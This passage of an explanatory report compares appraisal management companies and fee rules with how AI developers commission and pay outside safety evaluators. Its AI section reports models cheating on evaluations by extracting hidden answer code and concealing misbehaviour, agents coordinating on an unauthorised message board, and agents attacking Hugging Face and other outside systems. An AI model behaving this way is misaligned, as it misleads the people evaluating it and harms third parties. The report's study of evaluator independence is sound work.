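The FHFA study is the largest direct comparison of the two ways of ordering an appraisal. Shui and Murthy used 5.33 million purchase appraisals submitted to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, each marked to show whether a management company was involved. They looked for factual errors by comparing the number of bedrooms and bathrooms and the floor area in each report with the figures in appraisals of the same house for earlier and later sales. They also searched public records for recent sales that the appraiser had missed.

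The companies may have handled different houses or used different appraisers, so Shui and Murthy repeated the comparison with 4,504 appraisers who regularly did both kinds of work. Each averaged at least 20 purchase appraisals a year through management companies and at least 20 without them.

| Measure | All appraisals: with company | All appraisals: without | Same appraisers: with company | Same appraisers: without |
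|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value equal to the contract price | 26.4% | 22.7% | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Average amount above the contract price | 2.22% | 2.44% | 2.24% | 2.27% |
| Value at least 6% above the contract price | 1.05% | 0.81% | 0.89% | 0.79% |
| Wrong rooms or floor area | 1.31% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.11% |
| Missed a recent sale of the house | 0.98% | 0.89% | 0.79% | 0.82% |
| Comparable properties used | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

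With samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. Appraisals ordered through management companies matched the contract price more often than other appraisals, by 3.7 percentage points overall but only 1.4 points among appraisers who did both kinds. Those appraisers made about as many mistakes either way, even though they used a slightly larger number of comparable properties when working for a management company. Shui and Murthy found no clear evidence of a systematic difference in quality.

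The comparison within the same group of appraisers can't fully address the critics' main objection, which was about whom the companies hired. It leaves out most of the harm from sending an order to a cheap novice instead of an experienced local appraiser. The full sample includes that harm, and there factual errors were more common in appraisals ordered through management companies, but by less than 0.2 percentage points. By these measures, the companies don't appear to have hired much worse appraisers, though the study would not count a badly chosen comparable sale as a mistake.

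The study also can't show whether management companies improved on the system before 2009. By 2012, lenders that hired appraisers directly also had to keep loan production staff from selecting them. The study compares two systems that both have this separation, and suggests that paying an outside company to provide it brought little extra benefit.

Shui and Murthy then tested two situations in which the companies might do better. One was strong competition, which might drive out the weaker companies and leave those that produce better appraisals. But when they divided postcodes into four groups by the number of management companies working there, appraisals through the companies matched the contract price more often than other appraisals in every group. The gap was 0.6 percentage points where there were fewest companies and 2.0 where there were most.

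The difference between the two kinds of appraisal was similar all year, so the companies don't appear to have helped appraisers cope with the busy spring season. Both kinds matched the contract price more often in spring. For appraisals ordered through management companies, the rate was 25.7% in the second quarter and 21.9% in the fourth. Shui and Murthy suggest that overworked appraisers take shortcuts, such as confirming the contract price. This gives some support to the complaint about tight deadlines, although appraisers working directly for lenders showed the same pattern.

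An earlier version of the research by Calem and colleagues, based on about 800,000 appraisals from 2007 to early 2012, had found the opposite result on contract price confirmation. In 2009, an appraisal through a management company was about 80% as likely to match the contract price as one from an appraiser the lender hired directly. The gap narrowed over the following years.

Shui and Murthy give two reasons why their result differs. They studied a different sample from a later period, and the gap may have kept narrowing until it reversed, perhaps because quality fell as the companies multiplied. But the gap could also have narrowed because appraisals ordered directly by lenders improved. In 2009, a management company may have given appraisers protection that many lenders were only starting to provide. Once every lender had to keep its loan staff away from appraisers, the companies had less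 of an advantage.

### Customary and reasonable fees

In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress responded to the complaints about pay by requiring lenders and their agents to pay appraisers a "customary and reasonable" fee for the local market. Supporters saw this as a way to protect quality. According to RISMedia, the Appraisal Institute argued that low fees had left management companies with the least competent appraisers and that better pay would bring the best ones back.

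The Federal Reserve's rule gave lenders and management companies two ways to show that a fee was acceptable. They could base it on recent fees for similar work in the area, adjusted for the job. Or they could use independent evidence, such as a government fee schedule or an academic study, as long as it excluded fees paid by management companies. Anyone could still challenge a fee with other evidence. Some states copied this approach, and the Minnesota Legislature's *Reasonable and Customary Fees* is one example.

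The two methods can produce very different fees. Suppose management companies in a town have been paying appraisers $250, while lenders who hire appraisers directly pay $375. Some companies told GAO that the first method let them continue as before, relying partly on their own records from the past 12 months. By that reading, $250 is customary because the companies have been paying it. Under the second method, the appraiser would get $375, and the borrower would pay $500 if the company still added $125 for itself.

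In 1997, the Federal Housing Administration tried a stricter rule that let lenders charge borrowers only what the appraiser received, so a lender that used a management company had to cover the company's fee some other way. The agency dropped this restriction within months.

Better pay may attract better appraisers, but it doesn't make them harder to pressure. In the earlier example of client pressure, an appraiser who cleared $200 an order stood to lose $15,000 by refusing and $6,000 by yielding. If he clears $300 instead, those losses become $22,500 and $9,000. The higher fee raises the value of his licence and of the client's business by the same proportion, so he still loses less by yielding.

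### The Louisiana case

Louisiana tried to give its regulators a way to enforce "customary and reasonable" fees. In November 2013, the state's Real Estate Appraisers Board adopted a rule that offered management companies three methods for setting fees, according to the FTC's complaint (2017). The FTC alleged that in practice the board treated the median fee from surveys it had commissioned as a minimum. The board investigated management companies that paid less and made some agree to pay at least the median.

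About half the fees in a survey are at or below the median, so a company could get into trouble for paying what many other clients in the same market were paying.

The National Association of Realtors reports that seven of the board's ten members were certified appraisers, two represented bankers and one represented management companies. Appraisers therefore controlled the board that was setting their fees. The FTC's *Analysis of Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2021) describes this as a form of price fixing. US states can regulate prices, but a regulatory board controlled by people from the trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it. The FTC found that Louisiana had not actively supervised the board.

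The board also couldn't rely on the Dodd-Frank Act as a defence. The Act required reasonable fees, but it did not require a board run by appraisers to set them, so the board could have obeyed both laws.

The board settled without admitting it had broken the law. The FTC approved the final order on 5 April 2022, according to Orrick's *FTC prohibits Louisiana appraisal board from fixing prices* (2022). The order made the board repeal the rule and banned it from adopting any fee schedule. For 20 years, the board may not investigate a company because of the fees it pays, unless the board is following specific written instructions from the federal Appraisal Subcommittee.

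The Louisiana Legislature's statute *Fees; customary and reasonable; disclosure* still requires customary and reasonable fees, but the state's appraisal board has little power to enforce it. The FTC had alleged that the board's rule raised fees without enough benefit to competition. The case settled, so nobody had to prove whether higher fees had produced better appraisals.

### Registration and oversight

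When lenders moved their appraisal orders to management companies, they gave the choice of appraiser to firms that federal regulators rarely examined. Bank regulators told GAO that they checked how a lender supervised its management company, but generally examined the company itself only if they had serious concerns that the lender couldn't resolve. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not review the companies, because their contracts were with lenders.

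States began registering management companies in 2009, but their laws varied widely, and some states had none. Many states required a company to certify that it had procedures for choosing appraisers and reviewing their work. Utah also required a written explanation of those procedures. Vermont required that anyone reviewing the technical side of an appraisal be at least as qualified as the person who wrote it.

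The Dodd-Frank Act made state appraisal boards responsible for supervising the companies and required federal agencies to write minimum standards for registration. A company would have to use only licensed or certified appraisers and ensure that they worked free from coercion. GAO told Congress that the agencies had still not finished the standards by June 2012, and the final rule was not issued until 2015.

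The registration system is now running. Smith, who heads the staff of South Carolina's appraisal board, told companies that their national registry fees for the year to June 2027 were due by 30 June 2026. Registration lets the boards investigate a company and revoke its registration. But it gives them little information about whether a particular lender has been pressuring that company. The pressure on eAppraiseIT became known only because prosecutors obtained its e-mails.

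State boards have been adding more detailed rules, mostly about money. Illinois's administrative code covers written payment policies, including any charges to appraisers for background checks or access to a company's computer systems. The Kentucky Real Property Appraisers Board's proposed rule, *Appraisal Management Company duties and prohibitions*, would make companies tell their clients how much the appraiser received. The Kentucky Real Estate Appraisers Board took comments on rules for management companies until 30 June 2026. Louisiana already requires companies to state the appraiser's fee and their own fee separately. However, the client in these rules is normally the lender, so a borrower may still see only one combined fee.

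### Lawsuits over the combined fee

Federal law allows lenders to show the appraiser's fee and the management company's fee separately on a borrower's closing documents, but doesn't require it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the disclosure rules, chose not to require the separation because it feared giving borrowers too much information, according to *The AMCs*, an opinion article on AppraisersBlogs.

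Peck reports in *Could a Class Action Lawsuit Finally Unbundle Hidden AMC Fees?* that appraisers' organisations, the National Association of Realtors and many state bankers' associations want the management company's fee separated from the appraiser's. The management companies' trade association says it doesn't object in principle but points to a practical problem. Lenders must quote the appraisal fee at the start and generally can't exceed it. If a house turns out to be unusually hard to value, a management company can pay the appraiser an extra $100 out of its own share without changing the total. With separate fees, the lender would have to issue new disclosures. The association would support separation if lenders had more room to adjust the quoted fee.

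Borrowers have taken the dispute to court. In California, Lacey Timmins sued Rocket Mortgage and two management companies, Clear Capital and Core Valuation Management, arguing that a reasonable person would think an "appraisal fee" went to the appraiser. Her complaint cites research suggesting that Clear Capital kept 64% to 84% of the fees in a sample from several states, though those fees may not be typical of the company's work. Clear Capital replied that Timmins didn't understand the role of management companies, which includes hiring appraisers and checking their reports.

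The Stanislaus County Superior Court's *Ruling on Demurrers* (2025) allowed claims of unfair and fraudulent business practices to proceed against all three defendants, but allowed a claim of unjust enrichment only against the two management companies. At this stage, a judge decides whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling doesn't settle how much the companies kept or whether they misled anyone.

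A similar class action followed in Florida in December 2025 against United Wholesale Mortgage and two other management companies. Another Florida borrower, Clayton Bernholtz, sued CrossCountry Mortgage and Class Valuation over a $700 fee. *CrossCountry Mortgage sued over inflated appraisal fees* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the complaint criticizes them for not being open about how much the management company keeps. The case moved to federal court in July 2026.

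A separate lawsuit over unpaid overtime gives a rare look at how one company, Class Valuation, divides its fees. La Rica Golar, a former staff appraiser there, supplied a 2023 e-mail exchange to AppraisersBlogs for *First the Borrower Fee. Now the Appraiser Compensation in Court*. The client had paid $725. The company set aside $217.50 for management and called the other $507.50 the appraiser fee. It paid Golar 65% of that fee, or $329.88, which was about 46% of what the client paid. As her employer, Class Valuation also had costs that it would not have for an independent appraiser. Both cases against it were still pending in late July 2026, and neither court had decided whether the company broke the law.

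Lenders have other options if management companies become too expensive or too slow. In September 2026, two months before the deadline for a new appraisal form, *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) described an ageing and shrinking pool of appraisers. Some lenders planned to avoid delays and higher fees by skipping the appraisal where the rules allowed it, or by using in-house teams.

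### The lender is still the client

A management company can separate a loan officer from an appraiser. The officer doesn't choose who values the house, so an appraiser who reports a low value doesn't have to worry about losing that officer's next order.

But the lender still chooses the management company and can replace it, which can be easy because there are many. Peck reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have privately denied that any single company has more than 5% of the market. A lender that wants higher values can therefore move its orders to a company whose appraisals run higher, and the appraisers on that company's panel may never learn where the pressure came from.

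How well an appraisal management company can resist a lender's pressure depends on how much of its business comes from that lender. A company with 100 clients of equal size loses only 1% of its orders if it refuses an improper demand and the client leaves, so it may be better able to refuse than an individual appraiser. A company with a few large clients is in much the same position as eAppraiseIT was with Washington Mutual.

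A management company also does not remove the appraiser's reason to avoid valuing a home below the contract price. That may be why appraisers in the FHFA study behaved so similarly whether or not a management company gave them the work.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are better placed than lenders to notice a company whose appraisals run high, because they see reports from across the market. In 2011, their officials told GAO that the standardised appraisal data they were starting to collect might let them assess individual management companies and appraisers. Shui and Murthy later used such data to compare appraisals with and without management companies, but they did not compare the companies with each other. They recommended that future research look at the companies' incentives and ties to lenders.

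## How AI developers commission and pay for safety evaluations

AI developers have no equivalent of the appraisal management company, so they usually deal with outside evaluators directly.

Developers also do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and risks that a developer publishes with a new model, says the company ran most of the evaluations of its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models in-house. Outside evaluators tested versions of the model with and without the training that discourages harmful answers, and Anthropic considered their findings when deciding on the launch.

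### From invitation to test results

Either the developer or the evaluator can initiate a safety evaluation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside experts to test its models before release. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems, has also organised its own risk assessments and recruited developers to take part.

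In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the test software and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts, much as an appraisal depends on which comparable sales the appraiser chooses. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.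 METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement.

METR, an outside evaluator, relied partly on OpenAI's own test scores to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It also judged that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

Testing before a release usually takes between a few days and three weeks. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and evaluators have made public, using an AI model for the research and checking some of the results by hand. These are some of the more recent ones:

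| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
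| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice says that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5's evaluation came close to that length. METR first received the model four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks on the evaluation. Many developers don't publish how long evaluators had, so these cases may not be typical.

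Some newer engagements don't depend on a release date. METR's *Updates* includes one from October 2026, in which one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents.

### Money, credits and computing power

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, credits for using its models, or both, though some turn the money down. The company says no payment depends on the results.

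METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts free use of the models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks for a market rate. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company stay out of its evaluation.

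Like the old ban on contingent fees for appraisers, these rules don't stop a client from giving the next contract to someone else.

An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer for records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR took no fee for the investigation but used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. That is about 0.6% of the $71 million in donations that METR had secured over the previous six months, so it could probably have paid for the computing itself, but only OpenAI could supply the records of what the agents did.

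The amount of computing power also affects what an evaluator finds. In one cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator with too little computing power would have understated the model's danger even if it ran the test correctly.

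OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance out of its models, and asks those measuring capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This gives OpenAI, the client, some influence over the method, much as lenders used to suggest comparable sales to appraisers. However, the advice should make a model look more capable, and therefore more dangerous, so it seems unlikely to be an attempt to hide risks.

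Most of METR's money comes from donors, including foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes also said that rising pay at those companies made recruiting harder, so METR has to compete for staff with the developers it evaluates.

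### Confidentiality and who publishes

The developer usually summarises an outside evaluation in its system card, and the evaluator may publish its own report. OpenAI has released extracts from its contracts that set conditions on such publication. An evaluator must sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit any publication for written approval. Under the contracts, the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the contract terms are all confidential. In one extract, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for longer.

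OpenAI says it reviews evaluators' reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR had the same informal understanding when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Lucas Sato of METR listed some of the material that METR left out of an earlier report after OpenAI reviewed it. This included longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and background on an interim report. He said the omissions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. Such a list helps readers judge what a review removed, but they have to rely on the evaluator's word that the list is complete.

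Evaluators also keep some information secret voluntarily. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know the developer's identity and when the testing will happen, and they use codenames to discuss the work.

METR has negotiated better terms for some of its recent work. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the four companies had no right to approve the report. However, each could remove its own non-public information or withdraw from the project without a public announcement.

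Anthropic has also let an outsider judge what it withholds. METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. The public can't see the deleted passages but can find out whether METR thought the deletions were reasonable.

### The evaluators named in 75 system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) gives the broadest picture of the market. It matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or roughly two per system card.

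The same few outside evaluators worked for several developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Other funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. That funding was significantly more concentrated than if funders and evaluators had been paired at random.

The map contains only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss unreported payments and any evaluation that a developer commissioned but left out of its system card. If developers are more likely to leave out unfavourable evaluations, the published ones will look better than the full set. The 68% is also a share of all the evaluations counted equally, though a brief test may have mattered much less to a release than one that took weeks.

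### What current evaluations lack

Brundage and colleagues argue that most outside assessments can't support strong claims about safety because they rely on publicly available information and products. A reader often can't tell exactly how the evaluator ran a test, whether the result would hold under other conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding.

They also think evaluators focus too much on individual models. A developer can have a well-behaved model but poor protection against theft, or use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. An evaluator who tests only the released model would miss both problems. The results can also go out of date within days or weeks as developers change their systems.

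Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make these limits visible. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, the evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on one system. The second level requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole. At the fourth, the evaluator could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technology or organisation to reach the third or fourth level.

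METR's work in 2026 fills some of the gaps. METR assessed the four companies' internal use of AI, with access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in auditing growing, since several work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would get more work if it did. Their description of current practice is still credible, because METR and OpenAI have published terms that match it.

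### Documented cases of influence

OpenAI's right to approve publications gives it an opportunity to influence findings, but doesn't show that it has. There is much less public evidence of actual influence, and most of it comes from the evaluators.

METR gives the clearest account of a developer's role in an outside investigation in its report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it also gave METR feedback on the draft. In response, METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR says it was aware that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected its drafting decisions. OpenAI also limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100.

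OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how training had produced the behaviour. METR stands by its conclusions on the questions it answered. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 agent transcripts. When METR pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and provided many more, for a total of about 1,300, which a client trying to hide the facts would be unlikely to do.

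METR similarly admits that in its assessment of the four companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and rarely contested their redactions. METR says its need for good working relationships influenced some of these decisions. This is a mild version of the bias GAO warned about in appraisals. By METR's account, it affected the details and not the conclusions, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the claims METR left out.

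Short testing periods have led an evaluator to decline to give a formal assessment at least once. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, so it decided not to assess the model formally. Anthropic reported this in its system card and released the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo. There is no public evidence that Anthropic cut the time short to avoid a bad result, and competition to release models quickly could explain the schedule. Anthropic had described the arrangements for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as "fairly short notice".

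The best-known dispute about undisclosed funding involved FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research organisation, to build it. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results on the test, and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known. Epoch replied that its contract had restricted what it could disclose and that it should have negotiated harder. Nobody showed that the funding had affected any scores.

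Irregular, a company that runs security tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, has faced criticism for disclosing too little. In the summer of 2026, all three developers revealed that their models had reached the public internet during Irregular's tests and attacked outside systems. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, found "a lot of marketing spin" in its account.

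Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the recent discoveries had led to deeper investigations across the industry. It argued that the cases already made public had the same underlying cause, and said its audit was still under way. The publicly funded UK AI Security Institute had just given a much fuller account of problems in its own tests, including the number of incidents and the models involved. But Irregular was explaining its own mistakes, so it had reasons to say little even if no client asked it to.

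At least one evaluator has criticised a developer and kept its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of how Anthropic had assessed the risks of automating AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey of too few staff. METR still evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and it reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. By contrast, Mike Tipton, the Florida appraiser, lost work from the lender he refused.

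No case like Washington Mutual's is publicly known in AI evaluation, and nobody has shown that a developer told an evaluator which result to reach or dropped one for refusing. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that this hasn't happened, because no prosecutor is known to have obtained an AI evaluator's e-mails, as New York's attorney general did with eAppraiseIT's. The contracts are also confidential. If a fifth company had joined METR's assessment and then withdrawn, readers of the report would not know, just as "dialing for values" left no trace.

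### How AI evaluation differs from home appraisal

AI evaluators have far fewer clients to choose from than appraisal firms do. METR lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 involved OpenAI or Anthropic. Nine of the 12 included OpenAI's models, a far larger share than Washington Mutual had of eAppraiseIT's New York business. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR would lose no fees, but it would lose much of what it exists to study.

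A developer also controls most of the evidence, unless it releases the model for download. METR's other three evaluations were of DeepSeek and Alibaba models, which anyone can download and test without permission. Both developers are Chinese. Anyone can also send prompts to a closed model once it is on sale, but only the developer can provide its raw reasoning or a version without safeguards.

Some tests need even deeper access, to the calculations inside the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for secure hardware, assumes that developers refuse this access because it could expose trade secrets. After the Hugging Face attack, METR couldn't even query the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

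Economists could check appraisals against later sale prices, but AI evaluations have no comparable benchmark. If an evaluator calls a model safe and nothing goes wrong, the evaluator may have been right, or people may not yet have used the model in a way that would expose the danger.

Even a serious incident may not show whether a safety evaluation was accurate. In June 2026, METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected this. Less than two weeks later, about 1,200 agents, some of them running on GPT-5.6 Sol, began to use an unauthorised message board, where most of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Readers could conclude that METR had described exactly this kind of behaviour, or that it had trusted OpenAI's monitoring too much. Nobody can calculate the evaluation's error as a percentage, the way economists did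 for appraisals.

The people who fund AI evaluators may also want a particular answer. Many of METR's donors presumably give because they worry about AI, so a frightening report could help it raise more. Appraisers had no donors who gave because they feared houses were overvalued. METR has not acted as if this were its only incentive, since it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's most serious threshold. But donors' preference for alarming results and developers' preference for reassuring ones won't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator may lean toward alarm on one question and reassurance on another.

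A lender who wanted a loan to close never gained from a low appraisal, whereas an AI developer may have reasons to want either a high or a low score. A high score on a difficult programming test may attract customers, but it may also suggest that the model could do more damage. It is therefore harder to predict whether a captured AI evaluator would score a model too high or too low.

### Laws that require outside evaluation

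Lawmakers have only begun to require outside evaluations. The European Union's voluntary code of practice dates from July 2025, and Anthropic lists it among the rules its compliance framework is designed to meet.

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States toward requiring AI safety audits. An act signed there on 6 July 2026 will require them from 2028. New York also has an AI safety law, but lawmakers dropped a clause that would have required outside audits.

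The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would set up a national system of private evaluators, called independent verification organisations, licensed by the government to assess AI developers. It is still a bill. For now, none of these three American measures requires a developer to give an outside evaluator access.

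## Taking the choice of evaluator away from the developer

Most importantly, the Code barred brokers and loan production staff from choosing the appraiser, so they could no longer reward appraisers with future orders.

AI developers still choose most of their outside evaluators. A rule could give that choice to a part of the company with no stake in the release or to an outside body with its own list of evaluators, or it could require random selection.

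### Choosing inside the company

Some lenders worked under a similar rule long before the Code. In 1994, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which runs the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), began letting lenders choose the appraisers for FHA-insured loans. HUD's *Mortgagee Letter 94-54* (1994) barred loan officers and loan production staff from supervising those appraisers. It also made lenders share responsibility for the appraisals. If a bad appraisal greatly increased the government's risk, HUD could require the lender to cover the loss.

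An AI developer could similarly give the choice of evaluator to a safety or compliance office. The teams that build and sell the model would have no say in which evaluators the office approved, hired or dropped. A product manager with a launch in three weeks could no longer pass over an evaluator who had criticised the last model.

The rule works less well when senior executives decide which models to release. The Code's ban extended to the subordinates of loan production staff, so an equivalent rule for AI would exclude everyone who reports to a person responsible for releasing models. If the chief executive makes release decisions, nobody in the company could choose the evaluator.

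A bank's chief executive wants loans to close, but the bank makes thousands of them and loses money on some of the bad ones, so one low appraisal hardly matters to him. The conflict of interest is mainly between the bank and a loan officer on commission, so it helps to let another department choose the appraiser. An AI developer may release only a few major models a year, and each can affect the whole company's revenue, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. That conflict is between the company and the public, and a different office in the same company can't resolve it. Even at a bank, internal separation can fail. According to Cuomo's complaint, the buffer between Washington Mutual's loan staff and its appraisers failed after an executive took the loan staff's side.

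A developer could give the choice of evaluator to someone more senior. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the Illinois act, suggests that developers could appoint a chief AI safety officer or have a board committee oversee catastrophic risk. Either could choose evaluators. But a safety officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is in much the same position as an evaluator he can replace. A committee of directors with no shares in the company would be better protected. Choosing inside the company is cheap and would stop the crudest interference, but it gives an evaluator little protection if the leadership is determined to launch.

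### Assignment from a panel

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which guarantees home loans for former members of the armed forces, chooses the appraiser itself instead of leaving the choice to the lender. *38 USC 3731* requires the VA to keep lists of approved appraisers and select from them "on a rotating basis". Lenders therefore can't punish an appraiser for reporting a low value by withholding the next VA order. According to VA (2005), the law also requires VA staff to monitor appraisals by random sampling, so appraisers can't count on steady work if their work is poor.

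The Appraisal Institute defended this system before a House subcommittee. Wagner (2017), in *Assessing VA-Approved Appraisers and How to Improve the Program*, said the panel had about 5,700 members and was much better for independence than the private market. One panel appraiser complained of earning the same fee as a beginner, but added that "at least the assignments are fair".

The VA expects an appraisal within seven business days. In 2016, when lending was heavy, appraisals may have taken more than 30 days in some areas, especially rural ones. Wagner said lenders outside the VA programme had similar delays, so rotation may not have been the cause.

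Rotation probably also costs more than the cheapest alternative. The VA bases its fees on surveys of local markets. In California, one appraiser reported that three national management companies offered $255 to $350 for a standard appraisal, while banks that hired appraisers directly paid about $450. Wagner warned that a switch to the private-sector model would sharply reduce what VA appraisers earned. His association represents appraisers, so it had an interest in preventing that.

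There is less evidence about accuracy. Wagner cites a 2013 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which concluded that the VA's procedures helped produce fewer defaults and smaller losses than the FHA's. But the two programmes serve different borrowers under different rules, and either difference could affect defaults. In a survey covered by Inside Mortgage Finance's *FHA, VA Appraisals Come in Lower Than Contract Price, Survey Finds* (2016), estate agents said that VA appraisals came in below the contract price more often than conventional ones. But they said the same of FHA appraisals. FHA lenders had been choosing their own appraisers for two decades, so rotation can't explain a pattern that both programmes share.

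The FHA used to assign appraisers by rotation too. Until December 1994, HUD's field offices gave most of the work to a panel of about 6,000 appraisers, and the lender paid whichever one it got. GAO's *Homeownership* (1997) explains that Congress decided in 1990 to let lenders choose because it wanted to free them from relying on field office staff and expected uniform eligibility standards to improve appraisal quality.

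Assignment by officials had problems too. GAO's *Internal Controls* (1987) found that HUD field offices had overridden the computer's random selections and assigned appraisers by hand, without adequate supervision or records. An official who can choose the appraiser has the same opportunity for favouritism as a lender. HUD also paid panel appraisers to review one another's work, despite signs that this increased the potential for fraud.

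People disagreed about whether the change improved appraisals, and each side had an interest in its answer. The FHA's appraisal manager and four lenders told GAO that appraisals had become faster and better, and that HUD needed fewer staff. Former panel appraisers said appraisals had become less accurate and more favourable to lenders.

For *Appraisals for FHA Single-Family Loans* (1998), GAO followed up on the complaints by inspecting nine homes in New Jersey and Ohio. In eight of them, investigators saw serious defects that the appraisal had left out. At one house, a basement beam with termite damage rested partly on seven unsecured jacks. But former panel appraisers had picked the homes to illustrate their case, so the result doesn't show how common such appraisals were, or whether the old panel had done any better.

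HUD had also neglected its checks on appraisers. One Ohio appraiser received four "unacceptable" ratings in a year, and the local office took no action. GAO recommended that HUD set a minimum for reviews, and HUD later required field offices to review at least 10% of appraisals. Weak supervision may explain some of the bad appraisals that panel members blamed on lenders' freedom to choose appraisers.

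One of the FHA's main reasons for no longer assigning appraisers was the burden on its field offices, but that burden would hardly matter for AI. HUD estimated that appraisers did more than a million FHA appraisals in the 1997 fiscal year, but 75 system cards cited about 166 external evaluations in total, which a small office could have assigned by hand. Delay would be a more serious objection, because a developer may lose more from a week's wait than a home buyer does.

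### Random assignment in Gujarat

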